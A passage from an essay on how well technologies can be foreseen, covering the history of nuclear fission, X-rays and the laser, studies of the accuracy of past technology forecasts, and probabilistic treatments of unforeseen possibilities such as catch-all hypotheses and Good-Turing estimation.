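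Rutherford's mistake led Clarke to his law that distinguished but elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible and very probably wrong when they call it impossible. The historical record only weakly supports this. Rutherford was 62, but I. I. Rabi, who agreed with him in the newspapers, was 35. Oliver Lodge was in his late sixties in 1919, when he looked forward to atomic energy as a fuel without ash or smoke.

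Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Berlin earlier that year, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that he thought about it as he walked, and that the answer came to him while he was crossing a street. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September. Badash and colleagues suggest that the idea came more slowly. They report that Szilard first took Rutherford a two-step scheme using charged particles, which Rutherford knew would be hopelessly inefficient. Szilard told a friend that he had been thrown out of the office, and the rejection may have turned his attention to neutrons.

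A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. James Chadwick had discovered the particle only in 1932. Szilard's idea was to find an element whose nucleus splits when it absorbs one neutron and gives off two. Those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. If each split causes *k* further splits on average, then after *n* steps a single split has led to

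*N* = *k*<sup>*n*</sup>

new ones. With *k* = 2 there are about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. After some eighty steps, the total is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is less than one, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly one, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor.

This removed the obstacle in Rutherford's calculation, because the experimenter no longer had to supply every particle. But Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His favourite candidate was beryllium. According to a physicist's recollection on Web of Stories, Szilard thought its last neutron was hardly bound at all. He was wrong, partly because the calculation relied on an inaccurate published mass for helium. Some of the reactions in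 the patent also required heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements, but he could not raise the £2,000 he thought this would cost.

Szilard had only part of a principle in Arthur's sense, because he knew what kind of natural effect he needed but had not found one. Lev Landau reached the same point in 1934, when he said that people would be "all set" if somebody found a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them. Rutherford came close in January 1936. He said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. In the same month, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using nuclear energy seemed.

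### From fission to the reactor

The effect Szilard needed had already occurred in a laboratory. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of its nuclei, but thought they had probably made new elements heavier than uranium. That year the chemist Ida Noddack objected that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She gave no mechanism, and physicists ignored her.

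In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, tried to separate what they believed was radium from uranium they had exposed to neutrons. It was barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Their former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result over Christmas. A large nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can make it stretch until the electrical repulsion between its two ends pushes them apart, which releases about 200 million electronvolts. Frisch borrowed the name "fission" from biology.

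Late that month Szilard wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent, because indium, another candidate, had failed too. When he learned of fission in January, he cabled London to disregard the letter. Probably nobody had a better idea of what to look for, but he gave up just as other people found it.

Bohr's reaction to the news of fission was "Oh, what fools we have been!" Robert Oppenheimer, in California, at first thought he had proved that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs. Fission had been an unknown unknown to nearly all physicists, but the speed with which they understood it shows that they already had the necessary concepts.

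A chain reaction also needs fission to release spare neutrons. Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called this a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. By April, experimenters in Paris and New York had estimated that each fission releases between 2 and 3.5 neutrons. The actual average is about 2.5, so at least two in every five neutrons must cause another fission to keep the reaction going.

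Frisch at first had a different reason for doubt: he thought that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, there would be no uranium deposits left in the ground. Years earlier, Rutherford had reassured a friend with similar reasoning, writing that if the break-up of atoms could spread, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1972 French scientists found that uranium ore at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago, when uranium contained a larger share of the isotope that splits easily. Rutherford and Frisch had treated the lack of a known natural example as evidence that there was none.

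The remaining work was design. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Fermi's team, with Szilard's help, placed uranium among blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split the rarer uranium-235. The graphite had to be exceptionally pure because impurities also absorb neutrons. The team built dozens of experimental piles before one in Chicago sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The American Nuclear Society writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, but this omits the experimental piles and Szilard's earlier tests of beryllium and indium.

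| Date | Aim | Principle | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904–14 | Soddy, Rutherford, Wells and their readers | Nobody had it; Soddy noted that one atom's decay does not set off another's | None |
| September 1933 to 1938 | Widely discussed | Szilard, and soon Landau, had the chain reaction but no element that could sustain it | Sketches in Szilard's secret patent, with the wrong materials |
| January 1939 | Widely discussed | Any physicist who read the news could combine fission with a chain reaction, but nobody had shown that fission releases neutrons | None |
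| April 1939 | Widely discussed | Nearly complete, after the Paris and New York experiments | Early plans |
| December 1942 | A wartime project | Complete | Fermi's team, in secret |

Anderson, a member of the team, later wondered why Szilard had invented the chain reaction but Fermi had built it. One reason is that in 1933 the problem required someone willing to reason about an effect nobody had seen, while by 1940 it required someone who could measure how many neutrons a graphite block absorbs.

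### X-rays and the laser

Nobody asked for X-rays or described in advance what they would have to be like. On 8 November 1895, according to MiGFlug's *Moonshine*, Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a faint glow on a screen a few feet from a covered cathode-ray tube, a glass tube that carries an electric current through a near-vacuum. Something was passing through the cover. He found that it also passed through flesh but was partly stopped by bone, which gave it an obvious use.

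Clarke wrote that the most daring prophet had never suggested seeing into the body. This is true of seeing through flesh, but doctors had been looking into patients with lighted tubes since the early nineteenth century. They had a general wish to see inside the body, but they could not have asked for the method that Röntgen's discovery of X-rays gave them.

X-ray imaging needed hardly any design work. Many physics laboratories already owned a cathode-ray tube and photographic plates, so others could repeat Röntgen's experiment as soon as they read about it. This explains why X-ray imaging arrived in weeks, while nuclear energy took four years from the discovery of fission, even with the resources of a government at war. Such equipment could already make X-ray pictures in 1890, when Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, accidentally made one of some coins. He did not realise what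 it was until he heard of Röntgen's work.

The laser came about in almost the opposite way. Albert Einstein worked out its principle in 1917: light of the right colour can make an excited atom give off more light of exactly the same kind, so a beam can grow as it passes through a material full of excited atoms. Nobody used this to build an amplifier until 1954, when Charles Townes and his colleagues built one for microwaves. Theodore Maiman made the first laser, from a ruby rod, in 1960.

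Townes and Maiman had uses in mind for the laser, although Maiman's assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Townes wanted shorter waves for studying molecules, and Maiman suggested uses in communication, industry and medicine when he announced the device. Newspaper coverage focused on its possible use as a death ray. Most people later encountered lasers in printers, supermarket scanners (from 1974) and compact disc players (from 1982). These uses also depended on developments outside the laser, including printed bar codes, digital sound and cheap computer chips. The forecast about communication was correct, but that use needed glass fibres far clearer than any that existed in 1960.

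### Which part is hardest to foresee?

In these cases the natural effect was the hardest part to foresee. People could say what they wanted from atomic energy by 1904, and Szilard could say by 1934 what kind of reaction would supply it, but neither he nor Landau could say whether such a reaction existed. Nobody foresaw the effect behind X-rays even in outline. Once physicists knew about fission or X-rays, many of them saw what to do next within days or weeks.

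The laser is an exception, because physicists knew the effect for more than forty years before anyone built the device. Some of its most important uses came later still. A forecaster who had read Einstein's paper in 1917 would have known the principle but had little reason to predict its use in shops or recorded music. Design caused fewer surprises than effects or uses, but it took much of the time, so it matters most to someone who needs to predict when a technology will arrive.

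A handful of cases cannot establish a ranking. Writers remember nuclear energy, X-rays and the laser partly because they were surprising, and a set chosen from bridges, ships and farm machinery might make design look like the main difficulty. These examples also leave out technologies that were imagined but never built. Before his 1914 novel about atomic bombs, Wells wrote *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), in which the characters travel using a material that blocks gravity. Both novels described an invention with a clear aim and no workable principle, and only the bomb was later built. The difference visible in 1914 was that physicists had measured the heat coming from radium, while nobody had observed anything that blocks gravity.

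## How often do technology forecasts come true?

Wells can look like a prophet or a fantasist depending on which of the two novels a writer mentions, so a fairer test is to collect a whole set of forecasts and work out the *hit rate*, the share that came true. Paul Crabtree did this for the dozens of predictions in Wells's non-fiction book *Anticipations* (1901) and found about 80 per cent at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. But people remember Wells because he was often right. Counts that cover less celebrated forecasters, or judge more strictly, mostly give hit rates of half or less.

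### The main counts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with general technical expertise were at best slightly more accurate than others, and experts in the particular field had no advantage. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

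Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. This is weak evidence against the popular lesson from flight, that experts deserve little trust when they say something cannot be done. If such denials were unusually unreliable, predictions of no change should have been less accurate. The evidence is indirect, though, because someone can expect no change without thinking change is impossible.

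In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the list. They judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts successful overall, and about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. The experts gave high marks to satellite broadcasts received at home and the pervasive use of computers in business, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

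Each expert used a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", and 4 or 5 for a failure. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. This measure mixes up whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If six experts gave a forecast 2 and two gave it 3, its average would be 2.25, so it would not count as accurate even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

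Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thought Albright's method reasonable enough not to judge the forecasts again, and examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, 1:5 to 5:1, are probabilities of 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have given each item on the main list more than an 83 per cent chance. If so, they were extremely overconfident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

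Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features affected a forecast's chance of success. They used about 300 technology forecasts that a consultancy had checked for the US defence department. Only the forecaster's method and the number of years ahead had a significant effect. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 per cent of the time, but longer ones only 14 per cent. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, so the forecasters were not simply too optimistic.

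Mullins, a member of that team, later ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder where Muehlhauser worked. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All looked at least ten years ahead, and many were about population, energy or the economy. Her team could establish what had happened for only 435 of them, and analysed 423. The forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses at every time horizon and, unlike in the earlier study, no horizon did better than another. The forecasts that dropped out may have been the harder ones, since a population figure is easier to check than a claim about a new machine.

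The most favourable result is in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 or slightly later from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in the fields they knew, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Kott and Perconti call the overall accuracy "quite high". In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky gives a figure of 76 per cent for a study he does not name, very probably this one.

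Kott and Perconti helped the forecasters by leaving out statements too vague to judge, giving partial credit, and accepting a system that had worked in tests in any country, even if no army had adopted it. They also made the test harder by having the forecasts scored at least two years early and by rewording cautious statements ("possible, if research succeeds") as definite ones. The subject may matter more than the scoring, because a major weapon takes about two decades to get from concept to service. A well-informed writer in the late 1990s could therefore describe equipment for 2020 that engineers were already planning.

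| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Made by Americans, 1890–1940 | Various | Wise | Less than half true or coming true |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Up to 33 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Mostly under 20 | Consultancy's analysts | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made 1991–2000 | 20 to 30 | Ten US Army scientists | "Quite high", probably 76% |
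| Mullins | 423, made 1964–2000 | 10 or more | Consultancy's analysts | Better than uninformed guesses |

Ranking the forecasters by the last column would be a mistake because the studies used different rules. Fye and colleagues and Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the forecast date. Albright counted it as successful if the technology existed before the century ended. If someone in 1967 forecast that a device would arrive in 2000, the 30 per cent rule would accept any date from about 1990 to 2010. A device that arrived in 1985 would therefore pass only Albright's rule, and one that arrived in 2005 would pass only the 30 per cent rule.

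The 30 per cent rule also gives longer forecasts a wider target, six years for a ten-year forecast and eighteen years for a thirty-year one. Accuracy in Fye and colleagues' sample still fell sharply beyond ten years, and the wider target makes that fall more convincing. Mullins found no such fall, perhaps because population and energy use change more steadily than technology.

Despite their different methods, Albright's panel and Fye and colleagues both found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than the rest, and Kott and Perconti found a similar divide between technologies that handle information and those that act physically. Someone who reads only forecasts about computing will therefore overestimate the accuracy of technology forecasting as a whole.

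### Long-range political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids many of the problems with judging old forecasts. He asked them precise questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. The forecasts were for between one and 25 years ahead.

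In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that the accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell towards chance over five years, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite Tetlock's results as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, but when he published his book in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year questions had come due. Tetlock and colleagues returned to the long-range questions in 2023 and found that specialists had beaten generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes in borders. Everyone could already describe these events when Tetlock asked about them, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of unfamiliar technologies.

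### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but whose fame did not depend on having been right. All three are famous for their fiction, so Arb used only their non-fiction. It searched 475 files, about a third of what they had written, and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss".

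Karnofsky had a stake in the result because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics reply that nobody can foresee so far ahead. He counted only unambiguous predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right almost half the time, and Heinlein about a third of the time. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use telephone screens to study documents. Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad, but judged the three together to be "fine".

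The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed. According to Linch's (2022) summary, *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he considers the track record of futurists "overall quite bad". Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and nobody he could score got more than 10 per cent. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent.

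Luu's first objection was that near misses were left out when they should count as misses. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one category, so a score that counts near misses as misses lies somewhere between the last two columns of this table.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if all of that group are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
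| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Counting ambiguous predictions as misses lowers the scores by at most nine points, which is not nearly enough to reach Luu's figures. The effect is larger in small groups of predictions. Karnofsky also reports results for difficult technological predictions with a definite date, where Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. Asimov's hit rate for these is 83 per cent if the ambiguous predictions are excluded and 50 per cent if they count as misses.

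The larger disagreement is about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave Asimov credit for writing that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not have scored this, because no outcome could have proved it false. He also declined to score some predictions that an existing trend would grow a little. Most of the predictions in Arb's set could hardly be late, because they had no date. Arb usually filled one in, using the average for the same author.

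Strict readings can also be unfair to the forecaster. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb's scorers marked this wrong because they took him to mean travel for large numbers of people, though Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a forum reply to Luu, points out that someone whose fifty-year forecast is off by one year is wrong in a very different way from someone whose five-year forecast still hasn't come true after fifty years.

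Luu and Karnofsky also scored mostly different people. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did considerably better than the futurists he examined, even when their near misses are counted as wrong. Kurzweil is the main overlap. His admirers have claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions came true, but when Luu checked a list they cited, he found that four of the 59 predictions were right.

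Volunteers had also rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky notes that 52 per cent of the ratings were flatly "false". Another 12 per cent were "true". But volunteers chose which predictions to skip, so these percentages give more weight to predictions that more people rated. When Luu instead averaged the same ratings for each prediction, three of the 105, or about 3 per cent, came out as true.

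Luu is right that many of the predictions Arb scored as correct are too vague to show much foresight, but strict scoring can also, as Karnofsky says, reject predictions that gave a useful picture of the future and got only small details wrong. Someone would have to score the same set of predictions by both sets of rules to settle how much of the gap comes from strictness.

Automation may make that practical. Arb's project took about eight weeks of one person's work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two OpenAI models released in 2024 do part of the job on an article by Asimov. Across runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, and o1 found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the predictions matched ten of Arb's fourteen, and seven of the ten received the same score.

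Where the scores differed, the model generally scored predictions more harshly than Arb did. Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's and expected that more examples would produce about 90 per cent agreement. But a model that has learned to copy Arb's scores will also copy Arb's generosity. The test also covered only one short article, whose predictions were fairly explicit. Spicer was unsure whether the method would work on texts where the reader has to infer the predictions.

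### Hit rate and coverage

All these studies start from forecasts that somebody made. The flight argument concerns the technologies that nobody forecast. To measure those, one has to start from the technologies that later mattered and ask how many of them the forecasters had named. This share is the *coverage*:

hit rate = forecasts that came true ÷ all forecasts made

coverage = important technologies that the forecasters named ÷ all important technologies

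Hit rate and coverage can differ widely. A coachbuilder in 1780 who forecast only lighter wheels and better springs might have had a hit rate of 100 per cent, but he would have missed the balloon, the railway and the telegraph. A forecaster who listed every machine he could imagine would have good coverage but a terrible hit rate. A hit rate of 45 per cent, or even 76 per cent, therefore neither supports nor refutes premise 5, that experts cannot list the ideas they lack.

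Coverage is harder to measure, because someone must decide which technologies were important and how precisely a forecaster must have named them. Both judgments arise in assessing *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a 388-page US government report that the sociologist William Ogburn directed for the National Resources Committee.

Ogburn's committee picked thirteen inventions that it thought the government should study soon. They were the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol from coal, aircraft that climb and land steeply, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil). The table compares this shortlist with ten technologies that were important by 1960.

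| Important by 1960 | On the shortlist? | Where it stood in 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | Yes | The BBC had begun regular broadcasts in London in 1936 |
| Plastics | Yes | On sale for decades |
| Synthetic rubber | Yes | On sale in small amounts |
| Air conditioning | Yes | Common in cinemas, rare in homes |
| Antibiotics | No | Fleming had published his work on penicillin, but nobody had made a usable drug |
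| Jet aircraft | No | Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine that April |
| Radar | No | Several governments were developing it in secret |
| Electronic computers | No | Alan Turing had described a general-purpose computing machine on paper |
| Transistors | No | Julius Lilienfeld had patented a related device, but nobody had made one work |
| Nuclear energy | No | Szilard had his secret patent, but nobody knew of fission |

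The coverage is four out of ten. At least six of the thirteen inventions on the shortlist were in wide use by 1960, and a generous judge could add a seventh by counting the helicopter as a steep-climbing aircraft. The hit rate is therefore about half, similar to that of other forecasts.

The coverage figure depends on which ten technologies one chooses. Adding the cotton picker and the photoelectric cell would make it six out of twelve, while adding satellites and long-range missiles instead would make it four out of twelve. The shortlist is much shorter than the report, so a full check would require searching the longer chapters for the six missing technologies.

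The right-hand column is less sensitive to these choices. The committee picked technologies that people could already buy or watch, and left out ones that existed only in laboratories, patents and secret projects. People in 1937 already had the concepts needed to understand most of the six omissions. A physician could have understood a drug made from mould, and an engineer could have read Whittle's patent. Nuclear energy clearly depended on an effect that nobody had yet recognised, and the first transistor arguably did too. So if the shortlist is a fair guide to the report, the committee mostly overlooked ideas that someone already had. This supports the weaker reading of premise 4, that experts miss things they could have described, much more than it supports the stronger one.

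### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasting exercises for lessons about long-range forecasting. He concluded in 2019 that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, and gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964 one group of forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Forecasts with numbers are easier to judge. In 1972, someone predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. But Muehlhauser warns that making a loose expectation precise takes skill and effort, and this is especially difficult when the forecaster cannot yet describe the technology.

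Even a precise forecast may be hard to check, because the necessary figures are secret, unreliable or missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000 itself. A forecaster can name a source for checking the forecast, but cannot be sure anyone will still be collecting the data in thirty years.

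Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are, so nobody can check their calibration. New forecasting exercises can ask for probabilities, but nobody can reliably recover them for old forecasts, as the argument over what Kahn and Wiener meant shows.

A fourth problem is the missing baseline. Without one, nobody can tell whether a hit rate of 45 per cent is good, since anyone can do well by making easy forecasts. Kott and Perconti describe a study that allows a rough comparison. In 1981 researchers took eighteen possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about thirteen. Tossing a coin for each would give thirteen or more correct predictions about one time in twenty. But chance is easy to beat, and a poll of educated people or a simple extension of past trends would be a better baseline. Organisers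 can get either at the start for very little money.

Muehlhauser also doubts that most forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since few exercises included a plan to check the results. Organisers can fix a date for the check and use a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule gives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not, where *q* is the stated probability. For a forecaster who really believes the chance is *p*, the expected penalty is

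*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. She does best by stating what she believes. But a penalty due in thirty years, when she may have retired or died, is a weak incentive.

It is also hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, but people may use trends mainly for quantities that are easy to predict. A study could separate the effect of the method from the ease of the question by randomly assigning forecasters to different methods and giving them all the same questions.

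Muehlhauser's last obstacle is relevance. Tetlock chose his questions so that forecasters could look up how often similar events had happened, but a funder often has to judge projects with no clear precedent. Better design cannot fully remove this problem for a technology that depends on a new idea, because its closest precedents are other new ideas, and nobody knows in advance which it will resemble.

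A new exercise could therefore deal with most of the list, but each result would take at least ten years. It would still test only forecasts about technologies that somebody thought to ask about. To find out which important technologies the questions had missed, the organisers would need people who had not seen the forecasts to list, at the end, the technologies that had turned out to matter.

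## Can a probability be given to something nobody can describe?

Nobody can work out a forecast's coverage until the important technologies have arrived. A planner has to decide before then how much to allow for the ones nobody has named, and might try to give them a probability. This is awkward because the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to one, so she seems to need a complete list of them before she can start.

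### "Something else"

Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces part of a discussion, published in 1962, in which statisticians argued about this question. George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. He thought its probability was usually very small, though perhaps poorly defined.

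Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, and this matters because of how evidence changes probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E* is

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) ÷ *P*(*E*)

Here *P*(*H*) is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and *P*(*E* | *H*) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To get *P*(*E*), one multiplies these two numbers for every hypothesis on the list and adds the results. If the list includes the catch-all, its term in the sum is unknown.

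Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give an example with a food inspector. She assumes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1 per cent chance of containing salmonella, and each dish from a careless kitchen a 20 per cent chance. She tests five dishes and all are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in three thousand for a careless one. If she began by thinking the two equally probable, she should now think a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

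Suppose she had set aside 1 per cent for "something else" before she started. What the five results should do to that 1 per cent depends on a number she does not have:

| Chance of five positives if "something else" is true | Probability of "something else" after the tests |
|---|---|
| Certain | 98% |
| 1 in 32 | 66% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% |

Until she thinks of the strips, she has no reason to prefer one row to another. She can see that both of her hypotheses explain the results badly, which is a good reason to look for a third, but she cannot calculate the probability that one exists.

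*The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990) describes the same difficulty in the history of astronomy. The philosopher Wesley Salmon points out that the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe were not the only possible ones. To say how probable an observation was under all the others, someone would have had to predict the future course of science, which Popper thought nobody could do. Salmon's solution is to compare only theories that people have stated. Dividing Bayes' theorem for one theory by Bayes' theorem for another cancels *P*(*E*), the probability of the observation, so nobody has to estimate how probable the observation is under the catch-all.

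The comparison is sound, but it does not help the planner. The inspector can correctly say that carelessness is 3.2 million times as probable as care even when the real fault is in the strips. As Barnard said, odds between two hypotheses are not odds against "the rest of the universe". Another statistician, Dennis Lindley, proposed reserving a probability ε for hypotheses nobody had suggested. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to one, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance". Mathematicians use ε for very small quantities.

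Wenmackers and Romeijn accept much of this. They keep the catch-all but give it no definite probability. When someone states a new theory, they "shave" it off the catch-all, a phrase they take from the philosopher John Earman. Earman had doubts about the method, because if each new theory's probability comes out of what is left, later theories start with less and less.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson question whether the catch-all "none of the above" makes sense to the person using it. It means everything except the items on the list, and that person has no clear idea what "everything" includes. They concede, however, that people can have degrees of belief about things they cannot spell out.

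Forecasters can more easily give a probability to an unknown technology when they know what it would be for. "Some source of electricity that is not on this list will supply a tenth of the world's power by 2060" is a claim that anyone could check in 2060, whatever the source turns out to be. Such a claim is much harder to write when the purpose is also unknown. In 1894, a maker of medical instruments could have added "some other way of seeing inside the body" to a list of possible inventions, but only if he had thought of asking for one.

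### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists meet the problem in contracts, which cannot provide for events that neither side has thought of. Their usual model of knowledge starts from a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. In this model, a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves that such a model cannot represent a person who is unaware of some possibilities but otherwise knows things in the normal way.

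One of their examples is a man having a house built, who fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway where he wants it. They ask a model of his unawareness to meet three conditions:

- If he is unaware of something, he does not know it, and he does not know that he does not know it.
- He never knows that he is unaware of that particular thing.
- If he is unaware of something, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

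Suppose he is unaware of the driveway rule. By the third condition, he is also unaware of being unaware of it. The first condition then implies that he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of it. But by the second condition, the sentence "he does not know that he is unaware of the rule" is true in every state, and the standard model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state. He would therefore both know this sentence and not know it, which is a contradiction, so nobody in the standard model can be unaware of anything.

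Weakening the assumption does not help much. Dekel and colleagues also tried requiring only that a person aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Under that assumption, someone who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to using the same states to describe the world as the economist sees it and as the person sees it. If a person has never thought of driveway rules, the states in his mind should not include them. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that allows people to be unaware of things. But *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not establish its famous conclusion, and that standard models can represent two of three notions of awareness.

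Dekel and colleagues think a person can plausibly know that there is something he is unaware of, as long as he does not know what it is. So even if the theorem does all that its supporters claim, a forecaster can believe that an unnamed technology is coming without contradicting herself, but she still needs a way to choose the probability.

### Counting the kinds seen once

Past surprises are one possible source for the number. During the Second World War, I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on breaking the German Enigma cipher, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to that work a method for estimating the chance of seeing something new. If a sample contains *n* items, and *N*₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

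chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *n*

To see why, we can compare each item in the sample with all the others. Given those others, the item would have been a surprise only if none of them was of its kind, which is true exactly of the items whose kind appears once. The share of such items in the sample is therefore a fair guide to how often the next item will be a surprise.

Suppose a historian lists forty breakthroughs and sorts them by the principle each one used. Ten principles appear once, three appear twice, two appear three times, and the other three appear four, six and eight times. The estimated chance that the next breakthrough will use a new principle is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

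With only forty items, this figure is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's average squared error is at worst about 0.62 ÷ *n*. For forty items that is 0.0155, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable if the true chance is one in four, but not if it is one in a hundred. Even a huge sample may not help when the chance is small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the size of the unseen share without assumptions about how common the different kinds are.

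The estimate also depends on how the historian sorts the breakthroughs:

| How the historian sorts the same forty breakthroughs | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Into five broad fields, such as mechanical and chemical | 0 | 0 |
| By principle, as above | 10 | 0.25 |
| By principle and main material | 26 | 0.65 |
| Each in a class of its own | 40 | 1 |

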